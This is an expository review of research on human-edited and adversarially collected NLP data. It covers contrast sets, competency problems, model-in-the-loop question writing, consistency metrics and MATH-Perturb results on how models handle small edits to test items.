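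For inference, BERT's accuracy on one part of MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when the researchers scrambled the marked words (those edited or highlighted), and to 70.8% when they scrambled the rest. But they had kept only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words, so many pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, and they acknowledge that replacing more words caused part of the larger drop. The reviews are better evidence because most of their words are unmarked, yet scrambling the few marked ones lowered accuracy on Yelp more than scrambling the rest.

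This supports the view that annotators change words that matter, but it doesn't show that they change all of them. BERT did worse on Yelp after the unedited words were scrambled, which suggests that those words still contained some useful evidence. Words chosen by automatic methods, such as those a network weighted most heavily, didn't produce the predicted pattern, so human judgement seems to add something.

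The edits were also good training data for sentiment. BERT trained on 3,400 original and human-edited reviews scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews and 86.6% on Yelp, against 80.0% and 84.3% when trained on 3,400 originals alone. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of causal features in sentiment, most of which a single edit can cover. Their examples of what edits miss mostly involve sentence structure. A RoBERTa model trained on original reviews correctly classified a sentence that calls a film predictable but praises its style, whereas the model trained on edits classified it as negative by a narrow margin. Fan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

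Fan and colleagues tried to recover the missing features by adding two penalties to training, which requires no new data. One encourages the model to use evidence that works in both the originals and the edits. The other keeps the parts of the model's representation that don't affect its prediction similar within each pair. With human edits, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average accuracy modestly, from 71.0% to 72.7% on MNLI and from 91.6% to 93.0% on other sources of reviews.

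It is also hard to keep everything else unchanged. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider edits that keep the label, in a task where a model must judge whether a product review is helpful regardless of its sentiment. An annotator given a positive review assumes that the writer liked the product and writes a negative version. But the writer could have disliked the product and been sarcastic, and in their example, the same sarcastic writer would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. If annotators always assume the most likely situation, nobody writes the neutral version, and the model may still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that such edits don't in general stop a model from relying on sentiment. They recommend giving annotators several possible contexts.

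### Balancing single words

A third theory is based only on word counts, not on causes. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after "not" or used sarcastically. They call a task a *competency problem* if all labels are equally likely given any single feature.

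Real datasets deviate from this because of how people write and select examples. To represent the bias, Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. When a negative example contains "amazing", the annotator rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples with this word that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is

1 / (2 − r)

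With *r* = 0.5, the share is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share, and it makes even a slight bias statistically detectable. In SNLI, they found many such words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "near". They also gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most associated with that label than for the words least associated with it.

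Edits can correct the bias under certain conditions. Let *s* be the probability that the label changed, given that the word is in the edited text, and let *e* be the probability that the edit put the word there. Assuming that the edits to different words and the label changes are all independent, they prove that a word is balanced in the edited data only if *r* = 0, *s* = 1/2 or *e* = 1. The first means there was no bias to begin with. The last requires every occurrence of the word to come from an edit, which isn't practical. They therefore advise annotators to flip the label about half the time, whichever words they change.

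This advice applies only to the edited examples, but most researchers also train on the seeds. Suppose "amazing" occurs in 200 positive and 100 negative seeds, and each seed gets one edit that leaves the word in place. If every edit flips the label, the edited set has 100 positive and 200 negative examples with the word, and the combined set has 300 of each. If only half of the edits flip the label, the edited set has 150 of each, but the combined set has 350 positive and 250 negative. With one edit per seed, it's therefore better to flip every label. With two edits per seed, which is typical of the BoolQ clusters, the combined set is balanced when three-quarters of the edits flip the label.

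Gardner and colleagues checked their condition against the expert edits from the contrast sets. For the BoolQ questions, the median *s* across words was 0.429, close to the recommended half. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable association with either answer. Some of the original association probably reflects BoolQ's majority of "yes" answers, which would make any common word look biased. For the film reviews, *s* was 1, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. But by the argument above, many of those biases should be opposite to the ones in the originals and cancel out when a model trains on both sets.

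The independence assumption is the weakest part of this theory, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators usually insert "not" because it flips the answer, so the choice of word and the change of label are closely linked. The edits in Joshi and He's inference data violate the assumption in this way, and the negation cue became stronger there. Balancing labels over the whole dataset doesn't prevent this, so researchers would have to check the balance separately for the words annotators add most often.

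*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) questions whether balancing every word is the right aim. In reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label, but for different reasons. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Even if reviewers have no preference between foods, "amazing" will still predict a positive label unless writers negate such words exactly half the time, which almost never happens in real language. The link between "amazing" and praise is also likely to hold in most other datasets, while one between "pizza" and praise may not.

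Eisenstein concludes that word counts can't identify the harmful associations without knowledge of the task. Human editors can supply some of that knowledge. For example, an editor who knows that the food doesn't determine the sentiment can turn praise for a pizza into a complaint about the same pizza, which weakens the association between pizza and praise.

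## Experiments with a model in the loop

An editor who understands the task knows which changes should affect the answer, but without a model in the loop can only guess which ones the model will miss. Khashabi and colleagues used a model to guide their BoolQ edits, but had no comparison group editing without one. Most of the evidence on what a model adds comes from studies in which annotators wrote new questions.

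### Questions written to beat a model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the question, and a program calculated the F1 overlap between the two answers. If it was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The threshold was set low so that small differences in wording wouldn't count as model errors. For example, if the worker marked "New York" and the model returned "New York City", precision would be 2/3, recall 1 and F1 0.8, so the model's answer would be accepted.

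The researchers ran the contest separately against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, which scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 respectively on ordinary SQuAD questions. BiDAF was designed before large-scale pre-training. Each contest produced 12,000 questions that its model answered incorrectly, for a total of 36,000.

| Model in the loop | Attempts that beat it | Average time for up to five questions | Questions other people could answer | People's F1 on the test set |
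|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 88% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 85% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 83% | 73.7 |

A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer. The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the test sets before measuring human scores, and people still scored lower on questions written against stronger models. Workers evidently beat the better models partly by asking questions that are hard for people too.

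The questions also tested different skills. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of those from SQuAD, compared with 8% of those that beat BiDAF. Questions that beat the stronger models more often needed outside knowledge or facts from several parts of the passage.

The researchers tested how useful these questions are as training data by training RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each contest and comparing it with RoBERTa trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions. The table shows F1 scores. Natural Questions is a Google dataset of real search queries, and the DROP column covers only questions whose answer is a span.

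| Training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Models trained on the questions that beat BiDAF scored 39.9 on questions that beat RoBERTa, close to the 41.0 for models trained on the questions that beat RoBERTa itself, and they scored higher on every other test. Data that annotators collect against a weak model can therefore stay useful for training after stronger models appear. But the score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell steadily, from 80.0 to 72.1, as the model in the loop got stronger.

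That loss disappeared when the researchers added the contest questions to the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions. Adding the questions that beat RoBERTa left its SQuAD score about the same (86.5 against 86.3) and raised its score on the test questions from that contest from 26.7 to 45.9.

### How much depends on one copy of a model

The workers competed against a single copy of each model. Training starts from partly random settings and uses the questions in a random order, so retraining on the same data produces a slightly different model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times with different random seeds and tested the new copies on the questions that the original copy had answered incorrectly.

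The original copy of BERT had no exact matches on its test questions, because the contest only kept questions it got wrong. New copies trained on the same data averaged 18.9%. The figure was 16.1% for RoBERTa and 11.6% for BiDAF. People matched the recorded answer exactly on 63.9% of the BERT questions, so retraining alone closed about 30% of the gap between BERT and people, which means that part of BERT's apparent weakness was an accident of one training run.

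The researchers suggest putting several models in the loop, so that a question has to be hard for more than one of them. The same advice would apply to editing, since the workers who edited BoolQ questions also targeted a single copy of RoBERTa.

### A randomised comparison

*Beat the AI* compared its questions with those in SQuAD, which other workers had written years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a slightly stronger model of the same family), and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups wrote five questions per passage, using the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

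Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Writers working against a model earned another $0.15 for each question on which the model's F1 was below 40%, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. They could also submit questions that the model got right, which *Beat the AI* had not allowed. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for each model in the loop. The "fooled" set contains the questions that fooled the model. For each passage, the "random" set has the same number of questions, drawn at random from all those written with that model in the loop, and the "standard" set has the same number drawn at random from those written without a model. Each of the BERT training sets has about 11,300 questions.

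The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each training set, with ten runs per combination. They tested the models on the three *Beat the AI* datasets and on 12 other question-answering datasets from the MRQA shared task, which range from biomedical questions to trivia. For the training sets built with BERT in the loop, the table shows the average of the published exact match scores within each group of tests.

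| Model | Tests | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | *Beat the AI* | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa | *Beat the AI* | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| ELECTRA | *Beat the AI* | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT | 12 other datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 12 other datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on questions written against a model helped on other questions written against a model, but only RoBERTa made large gains. On the 12 other datasets, all three models had their best average when trained on standard questions. BERT did better with standard questions than with questions that had fooled the model on all 12, by more than 10 points on seven. The differences were smaller with ELECTRA in the loop, where RoBERTa averaged 43.4 with questions that had fooled the model, 45.0 with random ones and 45.6 with standard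 ones.

DROP was the main exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on standard questions, 34.1 after training on questions that fooled the model, and 38.1 after training on the random set. DROP's writers had also worked against a model, so it resembles the adversarial tests more than the other 11 datasets do. It also requires arithmetic, and workers who tried to fool BERT wrote more questions that need numerical reasoning (18 in a sample of 100 from the random set, against 7 in the standard set). But the numerical questions can't be the whole explanation, because the samples collected with ELECTRA in the loop had no more of them than the standard sample, and RoBERTa still improved on DROP from 27.5 to 34.1 with the random set.

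Adding the new questions to the 23,100 original training questions narrowed the gap between random and standard questions, but the fooled questions still lowered scores. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets when trained on the original questions alone, 47.7 with standard questions added, 47.0 with random ones and 42.2 with fooled ones. The fooled questions lowered its score on held-out questions from the original source by less than one point, so testing only on that source would not have shown most of the damage.

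### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

With BERT in the loop, all three models scored better on all 12 datasets when trained on random questions than on fooled questions. With ELECTRA in the loop, this held in almost every case for BERT and RoBERTa, but ELECTRA usually did slightly better with the fooled questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that writing against a model matters more than whether the question fools it. The two sets also overlap heavily. The BERT training set has 11,330 questions from 3,412 passages, or about 3.3 of the five written for each passage, so roughly two-thirds or more of the random questions should have fooled BERT too. Replacing at most a third of the fooled questions with ones BERT could answer raised BERT's average from 23.4 to 30.2.

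One likely reason is that keeping only the questions the model fails also concentrates the writers' mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have a wrong gold answer, and the model is right on 75 of the other 95. It fails the remaining 20 and, unless it makes the same mistake as the writer, all 5 with wrong gold answers. Those 5 are then 20% of the questions it fails, but only 5% of the full set. In this study, other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, which could have left many errors in the data.

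Selection also removes the kinds of question that the model handles well. Among the 1,130 development questions in each set, the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. Questions about people became rarer too. The fooled set therefore provides little training on dates and names, which many ordinary questions ask for.

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) gives more support to the idea that trying to fool a model matters, even when the attempt usually fails. The study also assigned workers at random and collected 2,000 questions in each of 20 settings, with three people checking every question. In the two simplest settings, workers wrote SQuAD-style questions either with no model or against a much stronger version of ELECTRA. Only 1.86% of the questions written against the model were valid and fooled it,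 compared with 0.63% of those written without a model. But an ELECTRA model trained on the questions written against the model averaged 58.8 F1 on the MRQA datasets, compared with 52.0 for one trained on the questions written without a model.

So the model in the loop had answered nearly all of those useful questions correctly. Trying to find a hard question probably makes writers avoid copying the passage's wording, and this helps whether or not the model fails. It is harder to explain why working against a model improved the results on outside datasets here but worsened them in the larger randomised study. Checking every answer may have helped, and so may having very few questions that fooled the model. Bartolo and colleagues also note that such benefits tend to be larger when the training set is small.

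### Many rounds against a changing model

The opposite happened with small training sets in another experiment, which collected data for much longer. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended to 20 rounds the process used in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the source of the ANLI dataset. In the earlier study, annotators worked through three rounds against successively stronger models, and the paper reports that the models became more robust while the test sets became harder.

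To make the experiment affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs from old books. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. One group worked without a model, another against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on the data collected so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers then checked the labels. After removing the doubtful statements, the researchers had about 7,000 per group.

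The test set was 979 statements that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without a model. Data collected without a model gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the data collected with the changing model led with 84.4%. That was 26% fewer errors than with the data collected without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that data. The data collected with the fixed model came in between. People averaged 93.2%.

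The late statements suggest why. By round 20, someone working without a model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which a reader can check against a single phrase, while someone facing the changing model wrote that Michael "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader can check only by counting relatives. The data collected with the changing model also had a more varied vocabulary and weaker shortcuts. A classifier that saw the statement without the paragraph guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 75.4% for the data written without a model.

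Statements written against a model cost about twice as much each. Wallace and colleagues consider them the better value, but this can't be true for a small project, since the cheaper data also gave higher accuracy in the early rounds. The training data had about 700 examples per paragraph, far more than an ordinary dataset. On MNLI and another outside test, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. Twenty rounds thus improved accuracy on the ten paragraphs but not measurably elsewhere. A dataset with many passages might give a different result, but the experiment didn't test this.

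### What the work is like

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own work as annotators. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. For a shared task, they wrote 100 questions meant to fool a strong question-answering model. Because they lived in different time zones, they sometimes worked alone and sometimes in groups of two or three.

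The platform credited them with 45 successes, but they counted 55. The 40% rule, which prevents easy wins for the writer, had marked ten of the model's wrong answers as correct. For example, the right answer to "What was Eric Fellner working on?" was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, and the model answered with the title of the first film. All four words of the title are in the six-word gold answer (leaving out "a"), so precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. The rule therefore counts the answer as correct, even though it names the wrong film.

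An annotator working alone needed almost 26 minutes per credited success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. The success rate in solo sessions rose with practice, from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth. The crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop* needed about 81 minutes per confirmed success, so expertise apparently helps a lot, although the two studies didn't count successes in the same way.

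The annotators doubted that many of their successful questions were useful, because the questions relied on complicated grammar. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest that the platform should also score how natural a question sounds. They mention two existing remedies for unnatural questions, mixing in questions from ordinary datasets and giving annotators templates to edit.

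Another safeguard is to measure how people do on the same questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) scores a dataset partly by the gap between people's and models' estimated chances of answering correctly. On this measure, a new set of human-written questions called AdvQA was the most adversarial of the datasets compared. The gap was in the wrong direction for another dataset, Bamboogle, where models did better than people.

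### Editing instead of writing

To address the problems they had found, Kaushik and colleagues proposed having writers edit existing questions until the model failed. A bonus for each question the model gets wrong encourages writers to find one kind that works and repeat it. Edited questions would stay closer to ordinary ones in topic and wording. The researchers also hoped that editing would reduce the cost, but they didn't test the proposal.

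Comparing the crowdworkers' edited set with its closest match, the experts' BoolQ edits, gives a rough idea of how much a model in the loop adds to the difficulty. RoBERTa trained on BoolQ scored 68.7% on the crowdworkers' set and 71.1% on the experts' edits, which were not written to fool a model. But nearly a quarter of the crowdworkers' set consists of unedited seeds. If the test portion has the same share and RoBERTa gets 86% of seeds right, as it does on BoolQ generally, its accuracy on the edits alone is about 63%. The crowdworkers' edits would then be about 8 points harder than the experts'. The editors and instructions also differed, so the model in the loop may not account for the whole gap.

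*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) directly compared editing sentences with writing them from scratch, for sentiment analysis. Workers were asked to produce sentences that a RoBERTa-based classifier would wrongly label as positive, negative or neutral. In one pilot, they started from a blank box. In the other, they saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could change it as much as they liked. Some made small changes and others rewrote most of the sentence, but almost nobody ignored it completely.

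The edited sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary than those written from scratch. Writers who started from scratch tended to repeat a trick once it worked. Dozens of their sentences attribute an opinion to other people and then reject it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". This is the repetition that worried Kaushik and colleagues. Potts and colleagues used only the editing version from then on. They also report that the edited sentences were more like natural ones, but the natural sentences and the text being edited both came from Yelp, so some resemblance was inevitable. Bowman and colleagues likewise got longer sentences when annotators edited existing text, without a model in the loop. Neither finding shows that a model learns more from the edited sentences, and the *DynaSent* pilots didn't test that.

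*Models in the Loop* comes closer to testing whether editing a question takes less time than writing one for question answering. In most of its settings, a model suggested a question about the answer the worker had highlighted, and the worker could accept, change or reject it. When workers didn't also have to fool a question-answering model, the most straightforward suggestions cut the median time per question from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds. The ratio of 0.66 is slightly above the cost ratio of 0.6 at which edited questions became worthwhile in the BoolQ experiment. All workers wrote five questions per passage, so the saving doesn't come from reading fewer passages, but some of it must come from workers who accepted a suggestion unchanged.

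These suggestions did little to improve the training data. The average on the MRQA datasets rose from 52.0 to 53.6 F1, and the scores on the *Beat the AI* tests fell slightly. Suggestions that the question-answering model had answered incorrectly raised the MRQA average to 54.3, still well below the 58.8 that workers achieved by writing against a model without suggestions. When workers had both suggestions and a model to beat, the best setting improved on writing against a model alone by up to 6.1 F1. This was the largest gain among many settings, so repeating the experiment would probably produce a smaller one.

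This is encouraging for Kaushik and colleagues' proposal, but the suggestions were drafts written by a machine, and workers had no reason to turn them into pairs with different answers the way editors of seed questions do. Testing the proposal properly would require randomly assigning workers to edit or write questions, with or without a model, and training on equal numbers of questions from each of the four groups.

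Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried two methods in which a program created sentence pairs and annotators only labelled them. For the same amount of annotator time, neither method produced better training data than having people write the sentences.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested suggestions from large language models with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers evaluated the model against those labels, its F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1) was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than it was against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Choosing a label differs from editing a question, but the risk for test sets is similar. If people approve or lightly edit a model's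 drafts, the resulting test may be too easy for that model, just as a test written to fool a model is unusually hard for it.

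## Tests of models on edited questions

The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, which experts wrote without a model in the loop, measured how well 2020 models handled small edits. Later tests apply the same idea to much stronger language models, using competition mathematics, well-known puzzles and simple everyday questions as seeds.

### Scores on the first contrast sets

Formally, a contrast set starts from one test item *x* with gold answer *y*, and a measure *d* of the distance between items. All the items within a small distance ε of *x*, together with their correct answers, form the *local decision boundary* around *x*:

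{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually of items whose answer *y′* differs from *y*. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two questions, so the experts judged for themselves what counted as a small change.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Five of these test question answering, and the others cover film reviews, the order of events in news articles, arguments for and against a claim, sentences about pairs of photographs, and grammar. For each dataset, they trained one of the best models of the time on the ordinary training data, then compared its scores on the original test and the edited examples.

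| Dataset | Measure | Edited questions | Original test | Contrast sets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | F1 | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| Quoref | F1 | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | Exact match | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 |
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| MC-TACO | Exact match | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 |

MC-TACO is a set of questions about the usual timing of events. One passage describes Tom as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model has to decide whether "every other night" is a likely answer when asked how often he drinks. In the edited passage, Tom has very healthy habits instead. Scores are low even on the original test because a model gets credit for a question only if it judges every candidate answer correctly.

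Scores fell less on some tasks outside question answering. A model that classified film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and one that judged whether an argument supports a claim fell from 90.3% to 85.7%. The datasets differ too much in size, scoring and editing style to compare closely, but sentiment classification again looks like an easier case than reading comprehension.

Part of the fall on BoolQ comes from the balance of answers. About 62% of ordinary BoolQ questions have the answer "yes", so a model that says "yes" whenever it is unsure gets many of its guesses right. On the expert edits, the most common answer is right only 50.7% of the time. Suppose RoBERTa knew the answer to a share *q* of the ordinary questions and said "yes" to the rest. Then

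q + 0.62 × (1 − q) = 0.861

which gives *q* ≈ 0.63. With the same *q*, the model would score about 82% on the edits. On this simple picture, less lucky guessing explains about 4 of the 15 points, and the other 11 reflect questions that RoBERTa handled worse.

In a sample of 100 edits, the DROP model scored 67.5 F1 on edits that added a step of reasoning, 53.2 on those that inverted part of the meaning, and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. The extra step hurt the score least, which is a little surprising. However, only 38 of the edits added a step and 25 changed the order of events, so the 20-point gap between the two could be chance.

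HELM, a broad evaluation of language models that Stanford researchers published in 2022, reused the BoolQ and film-review contrast sets to measure robustness. This extended the sets' use from models trained on one dataset to general models that answer from a prompt.

### How people did on the same edits

A model's score could fall because the edited questions are harder or have more wrong gold answers, in which case people's scores should fall too. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the ten datasets. They took at least 100 test items from each, with one edit per item, and those who had not written the edits answered both versions.

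| Dataset | People: original | People: edited | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Arguments and claims | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The researchers conclude that the edits are not much harder for people than the originals. This is convincing for film reviews, where the model's score fell more than 20 times as much as people's. For Quoref, people's scores fell by almost half as much as the model's. One Quoref edit changes a phrase about a villain from "armed with spy gadgets" to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", and a careful reader could be unsure who has the gadgets in either version. With about 100 questions, people's drop of 6.8 points has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the edits could be no harder for people, or could lower their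 scores nearly as much as the model's.

BoolQ wasn't one of the four. Khashabi and colleagues reported no human score on its contrast sets. The nearest substitute is the crowdworkers' edited set, on which people scored 89.4%, about the same as their 89.0% on ordinary BoolQ questions. But the 89.4% is for the majority answer of five workers, and the researchers had already removed questions on which people disagreed. People would probably do well on the expert edits, but nobody knows how much of RoBERTa's 15-point fall they would share.

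### Scoring whole clusters

Accuracy counts each edited question separately. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers the original question and all its edits correctly. Consistency is stricter because a model with a fixed habit can get half the questions right and still fail every set. It is also harder to interpret because it depends on both accuracy and the number of questions per set.

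As Johnson and Marasović did for ROPES, one can compare the reported figure with the consistency expected if errors fell at random. When each set has one original and one edit, this is the product of the two accuracies. For BoolQ, the 70 sets have 339 edits, or 4.84 on average, so the expected figure is

0.861 × 0.711^4.84 ≈ 0.17

| Dataset | Average questions per set | Expected if errors are independent | Reported consistency |
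|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2 | 30% | 17.3% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 79% | 77.8% |
| ROPES | 2 | 16% | 17.6% |
| MC-TACO | 2 | 5% | 8.0% |
| BoolQ | 5.8 | 17% | 59.0% |

Consistency on film reviews, ROPES and MC-TACO is close to the expected figure, so it adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

In the grammar test, the program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits right, but it got both members of a pair right only 17.3% of the time. The lowest possible figure with those two accuracies is 10.7%. The program apparently had a fixed preference for one of the two words and rarely changed it when the phrase changed, so if it got one sentence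 right, it usually got the other wrong. This is a clear case of overstability, which the two accuracies alone would not have revealed.

BoolQ is far from the expected figure in the other direction. A consistency of 59% corresponds to about 41 of the 70 sets, so RoBERTa's 98 wrong answers to edited questions must all fall in the other 29. If those sets are of average size, they contain about 140 edits, and the model got around 70% of them wrong, which is worse than chance. It may have misread a passage and repeated the mistake across questions, or kept giving the same answer.

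Some of the gap also arises because the sets vary in size, and a set with ten edits offers more chances to fail than a set with one. If 41 sets had a single edit each and the other 29 shared the remaining 298, the expected consistency would be 37% instead of 17%. Even that fairly extreme arrangement gives a figure well below 59%, so the errors probably cluster by passage. With only 70 sets, the 95% range around 59% is about 12 points in each direction.

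Khashabi and colleagues used a measure that handles unequal clusters better, the *consensus score* CS(*k*), which comes from earlier work on questions about images. For one cluster, CS(*k*) is the share of all possible groups of *k* questions in which the model answers every question correctly. The score for a dataset is the average over its clusters. If the model gets *m* of a cluster's *n* questions right, then

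CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. Take a cluster of four in which the model gets three right.

| k | Groups of k questions | Groups with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CS(1) is ordinary accuracy within the cluster, and CS(4) is all-or-nothing consistency. CS(2) and CS(3) give partial credit and allow a fair comparison between a cluster of four and a cluster of ten. But CS(*k*) doesn't work for clusters with fewer than *k* questions. The median cluster in the crowdworkers' edited set has three questions, so at least half of the clusters are too small for CS(4).

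People's scores fell as *k* rose, but RoBERTa's fell faster, and at *k* = 4 the gap reached 17 percentage points. The gap in ordinary accuracy was about 8 points when RoBERTa was trained on both BoolQ and the edited set, and 11 points when it was trained on the edited set alone. Khashabi and colleagues treat the wider gap at *k* = 4 as further evidence that models are less robust than people.

But the gap would widen even if neither people nor models had particular trouble with consistency. If errors were independent, people would get four questions in a row right 64% of the time (0.894⁴), and the two RoBERTa models 43% and 38%. The gaps would be 21 and 26 points, more than the 17 the researchers observed. RoBERTa was less accurate than people on the edited questions, but CS(4) is not further evidence that it answered related questions less coherently.

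### Mathematics problems that need a new method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of answer-changing edit in *MATH-Perturb*. A simple edit, such as changing the numbers in a problem, leaves the method of solution intact. A hard edit changes about as few words but makes the original method fail. A model that has memorised how to solve a type of problem should therefore handle the simple edits but struggle with the hard ones.

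Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds made one edit of each kind for 279 problems. The seeds came from the hardest level of MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition problems. The editors changed as little text as possible and made sure every answer was new. A second editor checked each answer, and the researchers also reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer. The researchers tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a brute-force program solves many of the problems. Selected scores are below, as percentages.

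| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The three models that reasoned at length before answering lost almost nothing on the simple edits, while the others in the table lost about 5 or 6 points. Every model lost a good deal on the hard edits. The losses given in the abstract, 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for the Gemini model, are measured from scores on the simple edits. Measured from scores on the original problems, they are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

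The hard edits also deliberately make the mathematics harder. For example, they raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number so large that a solver needs a general formula. A strong student would presumably lose marks on them too, but the main results don't include human scores. Readers can't tell from the models' scores alone whether a model used the wrong method out of habit or couldn't do the mathematics.

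To estimate how many errors came from memorisation, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. With so few errors, these estimates are very rough, but they suggest that memorisation explains a substantial minority of the failures and difficulty explains many of the others.

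An edited question can differ only slightly from its seed. In one seed question, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, they present in a specific order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It answered the edited version correctly in half of 20 attempts, and this confusion caused 30% of its mistakes.

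In another case, o1-mini did the mathematics correctly but sometimes answered the original question instead of the edited one. The original problem was to find all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited one was to find the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini listed both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of giving only 10. A yes/no model makes a similar error when it fails to respond to a single changed word, but o1-mini usually accounted for the change.

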